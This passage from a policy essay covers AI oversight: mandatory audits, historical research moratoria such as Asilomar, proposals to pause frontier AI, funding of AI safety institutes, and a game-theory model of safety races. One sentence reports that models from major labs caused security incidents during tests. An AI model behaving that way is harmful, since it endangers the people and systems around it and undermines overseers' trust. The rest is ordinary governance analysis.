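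The accord could still be useful if the companies publish those contracts. Outsiders could then see whether the auditor can examine internal models, speak to staff without a manager present, and publish critical findings. They could also see how much else the auditor sells to the company, and whether the company can dismiss the auditor early.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further with a frontier AI law, signed by the governor in July 2026, that the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first to require large developers to undergo independent audits every year. The audits start in 2028. Because the law requires them annually, a company can't stop when the findings become embarrassing, as it can under the accord. A draft federal bill from June also has a section on independent verification.

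The Gujarat experiment suggests how to make these audits useful. The state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them a fixed rate from fees collected from all the developers, and have a second team repeat part of the work. A regulator overseeing thousands of factories can recheck only a sample, but there are so few frontier developers that Illinois could recheck every one each year if it can find enough skilled people.

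Annual audits are slow for companies that release several models a year. A developer could pass an audit in January and deploy a much more capable system in March, so the state will also need prompt notice of major changes. Someone also has to act on a bad report. INPO had accurately warned Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom for years, but the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC closed the plant.

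## Pausing or restricting research

Tests and audits help only if people know what to look for. When research is too new for anyone to know this, scientists or governments sometimes pause it until they learn more. Such a pause, called a moratorium, usually covers one kind of research or use for a limited time.

A workable pause must clearly define the activity it covers, so that researchers can tell whether their planned work is included. It is easier to maintain when only a few organisations can do the work, because any of them can break the pause and the others need a way to detect this. It also needs an end date or a test for ending it, and someone with the authority to decide. Otherwise a short pause can become a permanent ban that nobody chose, or collapse as soon as one participant gets impatient.

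### How biologists stopped and restarted their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on some of these experiments.

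In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists to pause two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The committee asked only for care with other animal DNA. It admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said the pause would set back some worthwhile experiments. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when scientists would reconsider the pause.

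Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Since nobody was inspecting laboratories, this means only that no breach came to light. But few groups had mastered the technique, and they depended on the same funders and journals, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result.

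About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precautions. The lowest required little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene, and the highest required air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. For riskier work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The precautions were to be strictest at the start and change as people learned more.

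The NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm this. At first the guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress. Members of Congress proposed stricter controls, including a total moratorium, but none passed.

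By 1978 the NIH considered its own rules too strict. It relaxed them that December and required that any further change be published as a proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. In 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted that strain. By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist had proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

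### Praise and criticism of Asilomar

The pause delayed research only slightly, holding up two types of experiment for about seven months. The National Library of Medicine credits the shared rules with letting research move ahead safely and calming public fears. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, because the danger turned out to be small. The restrictions became looser as the evidence came in, which is more impressive because safety rules often outlive the reasons for them.

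Critics object that the organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. This probably made agreement possible in four days, but it also let scientists define the problem as one they could solve. In 1982 the NIH committee again declined to add a ban on weapons work because it reasoned that the 1972 treaty on biological weapons already covered such work, but the Soviet Union was secretly violating that treaty at the time.

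The other complaint is that the public had no say. Apart from a few lawyers and 16 journalists, almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city's review board then held public meetings twice a week through the autumn. Issues in Science and Technology notes that Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The universities would have attracted companies anyway, but the city's rules evidently didn't drive them away.

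Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of this period, remembered the aftermath less fondly. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Involving the public sooner might have avoided some of this conflict, but it might also have led to a longer ban, which on this evidence would have been a mistake.

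### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biologists tried a voluntary pause again in January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Leading flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, a few months after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It withheld new funding from research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask researchers who already had funding, or who used private money, to stop.

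The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. It ended after 38 months, in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such research before funding it. The government had specified which viruses the pause covered, controlled most of the funding and tied the end of the pause to a new policy, but it had set no deadline for that policy.

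The review that followed was narrow and mostly hidden from outsiders. In its first five years, the department reviewed only three projects and did not publish the reviewers' names. Little of the research may have been dangerous, or the funding agencies may have referred too few projects to the panel.

A grant for bat coronavirus research shows how hard it can be to notice a breach. The NIH decided that the work, partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, fell outside the funding pause, but it told the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, to report at once if a modified virus grew much better than expected. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to do this, while EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. The NIH also said that the viruses were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. Requiring researchers to report surprising results is a weak safeguard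 if the funder may not read the reports for years.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy covering more pathogens and experiments, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States, at least until the White House finished a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, a much stronger penalty than any in the 2014 pause.

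The order defines the restricted research more broadly than the 2014 pause did. It covers work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and would produce one of seven listed results. The broader definition closes loopholes, but scientists can't always tell whether an experiment qualifies. In the summer of 2025, the NIH flagged more than 40 projects for possible suspension, some of them on tuberculosis. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Because the suspension depended on that policy, the delay prolonged it. A default end date would have prevented this, but it would also have let the research restart without any rules if officials were slow.

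### Edited embryos and a breach that colleagues knew about

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers called it irresponsible to create a pregnancy this way until the risks were better understood and there was broad agreement in society. They did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met.

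In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this, but they carried no serious penalties, so a court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

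Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none disclosed them publicly, and there was no obvious place to report him. There were also many more possible offenders than in 1974, since many fertility clinics could do most of the work. The summit statement defined the forbidden act clearly enough, but nobody was responsible for detecting it.

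In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Berg, proposed a global moratorium in *Nature*. The moratorium would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Governments did not adopt it. In the United States, a clause that Congress first put in the FDA's annual funding law in 2015 stops the agency from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Commercial interest is growing, and in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing can be made safe. The same year, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

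### The ban on supersonic flight over land

A restriction on use can last much longer than a research pause. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test residents' reactions to sonic booms. By the end, about a quarter of them said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

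The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was easy to enforce because few companies could build supersonic aircraft and people on the ground could hear violations. But the rule limited speed when the problem was noise, and it set no criteria for lifting the ban. A manufacturer could not have sold even a much quieter supersonic aircraft for flights between New York and Los Angeles, so manufacturers had less reason to design one. The ban is unlikely to be the only reason supersonic travel failed to spread, since Concorde flew mainly across the Atlantic and burned a lot of fuel.

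In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land and replace it with noise limits. Five months earlier, a test aircraft built by the American company Boom had broken the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. If regulators could have agreed on a number in 1973, a noise limit would have protected people in Oklahoma City as well as the ban did, and it would have rewarded quieter designs for five decades.

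### Why some restraint lasts

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for technologies that people held back despite strong incentives to pursue them. It draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate). The group estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that amount.

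In these cases restraint lasted partly because it became a social norm. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing in medicine, which might have hurt more than a fine. Regulators also had little reason to relent, since they get more blame for accidents than for delays. Restraint also reinforced itself by preventing research that could have answered objections. For example, opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but showing this would require experiments.

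Small scientific communities had unusual influence early on. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal defied the norm, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a few respected people can evidently disappear quickly when one of them abandons it.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. The benefits of nuclear power and faster vaccines went largely to the public rather than to companies. AI developers, by contrast, expect to earn enormous sums. The cases also include only technologies that people held back, so they show that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

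In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, AI Impacts extends the list to biological weapons, cloned soldiers and others, and finds that most global pauses on record lasted about 50 years. It uses these cases to argue that a long halt to AI would not require a worldwide police state. Innovation usually depends on a few places with skilled people, money and reliable laws, so work that regulation stops there often does not move elsewhere. Copying is much easier than inventing, so it is harder to stop a technology from spreading once someone has built it. For AI, this favours an early pause over a late one.

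### Calls to slow AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also called for governments to step in if companies did not act. Thousands of people signed it, but no major developer stopped and no government stepped in. No one could check whether a company was complying.

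That September, Anthropic adopted a policy for itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. First, its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company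 alone. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Instead of the pause, the company now publishes safety goals that it grades itself on, and a risk report every three to six months.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw this as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's point about ambiguity is serious, since a pause needs a trigger that people can recognise. But the policy was meant for exactly the situation where competitors were moving fast and stopping was expensive. Other companies and governments can't plan around a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping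 it becomes expensive.

By June, Anthropic was calling for a way for leading laboratories in several countries to coordinate a slowdown or pause, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) reported the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted the call was genuine and said he thought the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

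In September Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. CNN's Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

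Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, which InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes in some detail. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. (The SAFE AI bill would let CAISI limit the pace of development more generally.)

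| Proposal | What has to stop | Who has to stop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Every laboratory | After at least six months |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Developing and deploying more capable models | Anthropic | When Anthropic has adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's trial | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | After 14 days |
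| Amodei's proposed law | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Frontier developers | After 60 to 90 days, unless a regulator extends it |

The effect of requiring a company to wait before using a new model for research depends heavily on the length of the wait. If the company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days to use each model in developing its successor. A 90-day wait would leave none, so the company could use each model only to develop the one after next. It could still use its older models for research, so progress would slow rather than stop.

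In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. The two disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is, and a short pause would not settle that.

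AI meets some of the conditions for a workable pause. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and AI Impacts notes that they depend on a supply chain in which only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages. Large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide completely, although an inspector may have trouble telling what the computers inside are doing. A pause on research is much harder to verify, because a small team can work out a better training method with far less hardware. Limits on the size of training runs also weaken as training methods improve, as do the computation thresholds in current AI laws.

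Of the conditions for a pause, AI most lacks a test for ending it and someone to apply that test. In 1975, biologists could match each experiment to a type of laboratory, and could later test whether their weakened bacteria survived outside it. AI developers have no comparable test of whether a model is safe enough to continue developing, and under a voluntary pause the company that loses money by waiting also decides when to resume. Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company. If it let them confirm when each model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve another model, other people could at least check whether the company had kept to its 14-day wait.

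## Paying for oversight, and why it is underfunded

Governments usually spend little on inspectors, evaluators and review panels compared with what they spend on the technology itself. Oversight budgets are hard to compare because one may fund reactor inspectors, another philosophers, and a third mostly conference interpreters.

### What earlier programmes spent

| Programme | Money or staff | What the figure covers |
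|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | 3 to 5 percent of the American funders' yearly genome budgets | Research grants on ethical, legal and social questions |
| US National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2006 | $37.7 million, just under 3 percent of the total | Research that agencies classed as mainly about health, safety and environmental risk |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1995 | About $22 million a year and 143 permanent staff | Reports for Congress on technologies of every kind |
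| Biological Weapons Convention | Four staff in the support unit, and less than $2 million a year for the whole convention | Meetings and help for governments, with no inspections |
| IAEA safeguards, early 2020s | About €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions | Inspectors, cameras, seals and laboratory analysis |

A set-aside is a fixed share of a development budget that funders reserve for studying or managing the technology's risks. The best-known example comes from the Human Genome Project. James Watson announced it in 1988 when he took charge of the NIH's genome work. The NIH began by setting aside about 3 percent of its genome budget, and Congress raised the minimum to 5 percent in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3 percent of its own genome budget. The United States spent roughly $3 billion on the project over 13 years, so 3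 to 5 percent of the total would be $90 million to $150 million.

Nanotechnology funding had no fixed share for risk research, and agencies decided for themselves which projects counted. When the Government Accountability Office checked the 2006 list, it found that 22 of the 119 projects, with about 18 percent of the money, were not mainly about risk. Some explored how to use nanomaterials to clean up pollution. Without those 22 projects, risk research's share of nanotechnology funding falls from 2.8 to 2.3 percent. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, applied a stricter test to 2005 spending and found only $11 million of research highly relevant to risk, less than a third of what the agencies had reported.

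The Biological Weapons Convention's budget is tiny partly because its support unit has no inspectors to pay. The 1972 treaty gave nobody the task of verifying that countries comply. The budget would be far too small for verification, but that doesn't show whether the unit's four people are enough for the work they have. Of the five programmes, only the IAEA's pays for routine inspections.

### What governments spend on AI oversight

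Congress gave CAISI, the American testing center, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked to increase CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The same request would cut the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about 28 percent, excluding projects that Congress had added.

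In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the center, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stopped the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. FedScoop reported that by July the White House's science director also supported giving the center more resources.

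Britain spends considerably more. Its science department, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, or about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how long this must last. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year. According to AISI, the institute tests models and advises governments, but it also does its own research and has more than £15 million for grants. Only part of its budget therefore pays for checking companies.

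Staff numbers are more informative than budget figures for the EU AI Office. It had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In August the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives an older budget figure of €46.5 million. The office also promotes the use of AI, so neither the 140 staff nor the €46.5 million measures supervision alone.

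Spending on AI safety research is harder to estimate. Rough public estimates put philanthropic support for it at somewhat more than $100 million a year in the mid-2020s. AI companies probably spend more than that, but they seldom publish a figure, and to produce one they would have to decide what counts as safety research, a problem the nanotechnology agencies also faced. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions better makes it safer but also easier to sell.

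At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres. At that rate, they spend CAISI's $15 million about every 12 minutes. This comparison, popular with people who want a larger CAISI, mostly shows how expensive data centres are, because the cost of testing a model isn't a fixed percentage of the cost of building it.

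### Why oversight gets too little money

Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for this underfunding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a large group benefits from something whether or not they pay for it, each member has a reason to let others pay. Stigler's theory of capture relies on a similar imbalance, but Olson's argument applies even when no company lobbies the regulator.

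The Biological Weapons Convention fits Olson's theory well. Every country is safer if the treaty works, including those that pay late, and late payments have at times put the convention's meetings at risk. Olson also explained that large groups can get around this problem by forcing members to pay, as governments do with taxes and many unions have done with dues. The benefits of reactor safety are spread just as thinly as those of the treaty, but Congress forces reactor owners to pay for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has had roughly $950 million a year. Olson's theory therefore predicts underfunding mainly where paying is optional or depends on a new vote each year.

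Oversight is also underfunded because nobody sees the disasters it prevents. If this matters, funding should rise after visible scares, and it often does. IAEA members held the agency's budget almost flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, when they agreed to a substantial increase amid alarm about nuclear terrorism and secret weapons programmes. Hürriyet Daily News noted that Britain's extra £120 million came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he could imagine CAISI getting a similar increase once "some scary thing happens".

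The OTA's closure shows that visible benefits may not be enough to keep an oversight body funded. Its supporters said that one review of a Social Security Administration computer purchase saved hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to fund the office for more than a decade. Congress closed it in 1995 because the new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and some members thought the office was slow or duplicated work done elsewhere. It had readers on many committees, but few people outside Washington would have noticed its absence.

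Project managers also have reasons to underspend on safety. A manager who pays for a safety study may miss a milestone, and if the study finds nothing, it looks like a waste. For example, Milton Shaw, who controlled reactor research at the AEC, had a schedule for the breeder reactor, and doubts about emergency cooling only threatened it. More recently, in July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that. By then, both of its leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

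Regulators also struggle to match industry pay. Transformer found that the EU AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than a million dollars a year. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for CAISI's technical staff, which was the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington at the time.

Low pay makes hiring harder, but it can't explain the whole difference between these bodies. CAISI, despite its limits, has a reputation for some of the best technical staff in Washington. The British institute had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It could pay more than most of the civil service, though still far less than the companies, and it could hire people of nearly any nationality. The AI Office had to hire EU citizens and took months to do it, so some candidates accepted other jobs while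 they waited. A government can make offers faster than that even if it can't afford industry salaries.

### A race between two teams

Competition can also make developers cut their own safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

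A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose teams A and B know each other's capabilities, A is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win the race by choosing a level just below 0.2. B would then have almost a 20 percent chance of success, which it prefers to none. A can be sure of winning the race only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because then B can't overtake it even by abandoning safety completely. Even with A's lead, the chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

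With an enmity of 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6. B could still win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, but that would be worth no more to B than letting A win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In general, A's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1.

| A's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
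| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Surprisingly, information can increase the danger in this model. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one-third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities, the average lead is only one-sixth and the chance rises to 83 percent. A regulator therefore has reason to be careful about publishing exactly how far ahead each company is, although it could still publish whether each one meets a safety standard.

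The original model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If inspectors could hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5, B could no longer win by abandoning safety. In the first example, A could then raise its own level to just under 0.8, above the required minimum, and still win, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 70 percent to about 20 percent. The rule works only if the inspectors can measure safety and have authority over both teams, and a company whose main rival is abroad will doubt that they have that authority.

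Some of the history fits the model. Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus when it avoided simulator training for the 737 MAX, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. American utilities, which mostly did not compete with one another, found it much easier to cooperate on safety. But the model treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race. Aircraft makers have competed fiercely for decades while flying became far safer, partly because regulators set a minimum and partly because airlines don't want aircraft with a reputation for being unsafe. Developers whose customers punish unsafe products have less reason to cut safety than the teams in the model.

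### Whether the genome money changed policy

Critics of the genome set-aside called it a jobs programme for bioethicists. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the project's working group on these questions in the mid-1990s, later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no good way to turn research into policy.

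The set-aside did influence some policy. In 1995 members of the working group helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, and the next year Congress barred group health plans from treating genetic information alone as a pre-existing condition. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act followed in 2008 and extended protection to individual health insurance and employment. Researchers funded by the set-aside had documented people's fears about discrimination and worked out what a law should cover. Patient groups and a few persistent legislators also deserve much of the credit, since the first version of the bill dates from 1995 and the evidence alone was not enough to pass it.

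The programme had less effect on genetic testing. In 1997 a task force that grew out of it recommended closer oversight of tests that laboratories develop and sell themselves. The FDA did not issue a general rule on such tests until 2024, and a federal court struck it down the following year.

The money led to policies as well as papers, but the policies came slowly and only where someone with power took up the work. This is a serious limit for a technology that changes every few months. CAISI now has a similar problem. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but it would not ensure that anyone took the results into account.

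### Set-asides, fees, taxes, levies and donations

| Source of money | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Genome research | The share has no necessary connection to the size of the risk |
| Fees from regulated companies | The NRC | Income depends on the industry, which gains influence over the budget |
| General taxation | The OTA, CAISI | One budget vote can end it |
| Levy for a specific purpose | The US Nuclear Waste Fund | The government may collect the money and not use it |
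| Philanthropy | Research on nuclear policy | Donors can leave, and cannot compel companies to do anything |

A set-aside is easy to defend in a budget negotiation because it grows with the programme and nobody has to argue for it each year. But the right share depends on how dangerous the technology is, and 5 percent could be far too much or far too little. A set-aside also encourages people to relabel existing work so that it counts, so someone outside the programme needs to audit what the money pays for, as the nanotechnology figures show.

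Fees have given the NRC much steadier funding than most oversight bodies get. Since 1990 Congress has required the commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Today it recovers nearly all of that budget, excluding certain activities. Reactor owners pay an annual fee of more than $5 million per reactor, and companies pay by the hour for reviews of their applications.

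The annual fee becomes a problem when an industry shrinks. If 100 reactors share $500 million of costs, each pays $5 million. If 20 close and the costs stay the same, the remaining 80 pay $6.25 million each, which may push a struggling plant towards closure. Congress capped the annual fee in 2018 partly for this reason. Companies that pay fees also expect a say in what they get, as the drug industry does when the FDA's user-fee law comes up for renewal.

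Frontier AI developers could afford to fund oversight without much difficulty. If six large developers split equally the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs each year, each would pay $14 million. As with any industry-funded oversight, it is harder to keep the companies that pay for the work from controlling it. Congress could set the fee by formula and direct it into a general account, so that a company unhappy with its test results could not reduce the evaluator's income.

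General taxation avoids that problem, but the overseer must then compete for money with everything else the government funds. It is probably the best source for work on foreign models, or on open models with no obvious owner to charge, since domestic companies would object to paying for it. A budget fixed for several years, like Britain's to 2030, offers some protection, though a later government can change it.

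A levy charges a whole industry for a common purpose. From 1983, American utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity towards a permanent site for their waste. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but the country never opened a site, and in 2013 a court told the government to stop charging the fee. A levy on computing power or AI revenue could also raise money without achieving its purpose unless the law says who may spend the money and when.

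The EU's Digital Services Act requires the European Commission to charge very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee, which the Commission says is meant to give it enough staff, expertise and money to supervise them. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss can pay nothing, however much work it takes to supervise. The AI Act has no such fee, and this formula would suit AI badly because several developers have run huge losses while building their most powerful models.

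Philanthropy can move quickly and pay for work that governments find awkward, but its support is unreliable. The MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest private supporters of research on nuclear risks until it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and many small organisations had no obvious replacement. A few donors also dominate AI safety funding. One of the major donors, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its coverage of CAISI. Disclosure helps, but when the same donors support much of the research, advocacy and journalism, fewer people are in a position to notice a shared mistake.

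The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which charities and companies could support NIST and its centers. IFP recommends the foundation for talent programmes and partnerships. It would be a poor way to fund tests of donors' own models, because donors can stop giving at any time.

### When more money buys delay

People who want faster innovation argue that a larger regulator finds more work to do. Each extra specialist can raise another question, which the applicant must spend time and money answering, and nobody at the agency gets credit for deciding a question was unnecessary. The NRC's hourly fees make this worse, because applicants also pay for the time its staff spend on each question.

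The NRC grew to about 4,000 staff around 2010, when it expected a wave of new reactors. Most of them were never built, and the commission shrank by more than a quarter over the next decade or so. The smaller staff later finished the technical review of TerraPower's reactor nine months early. Serious accidents did not become more common as staffing fell, but they are so rare that this is only weak evidence.

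The opposite happened in drug regulation, where the FDA hired hundreds of reviewers in the 1990s and approved drugs faster. Both outcomes are possible because more reviewers shorten the queue if the requirements stay the same, but every application takes longer if managers use the new staff to add requirements. The FDA also had deadlines to meet, while the NRC mostly charged for its time.

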